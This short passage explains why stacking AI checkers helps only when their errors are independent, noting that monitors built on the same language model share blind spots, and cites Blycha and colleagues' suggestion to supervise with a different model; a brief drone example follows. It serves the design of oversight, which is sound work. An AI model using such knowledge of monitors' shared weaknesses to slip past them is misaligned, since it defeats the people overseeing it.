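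Extra checkers help only if they make different mistakes. If two checkers each miss one bad action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, about one bad action in a hundred will get past both. If both use the same language model, they may misread the same sentence and still miss one in ten. Blycha and colleagues therefore suggest running the learning program on a different model from the one it supervises. Different models may still make some of the same mistakes, because their training text overlaps.

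A rule about image quality would probably help the drone above the clouds more than another language model would. But the planner would have to think of the rule before launch, and it would not help if fresh snow had covered the climber.
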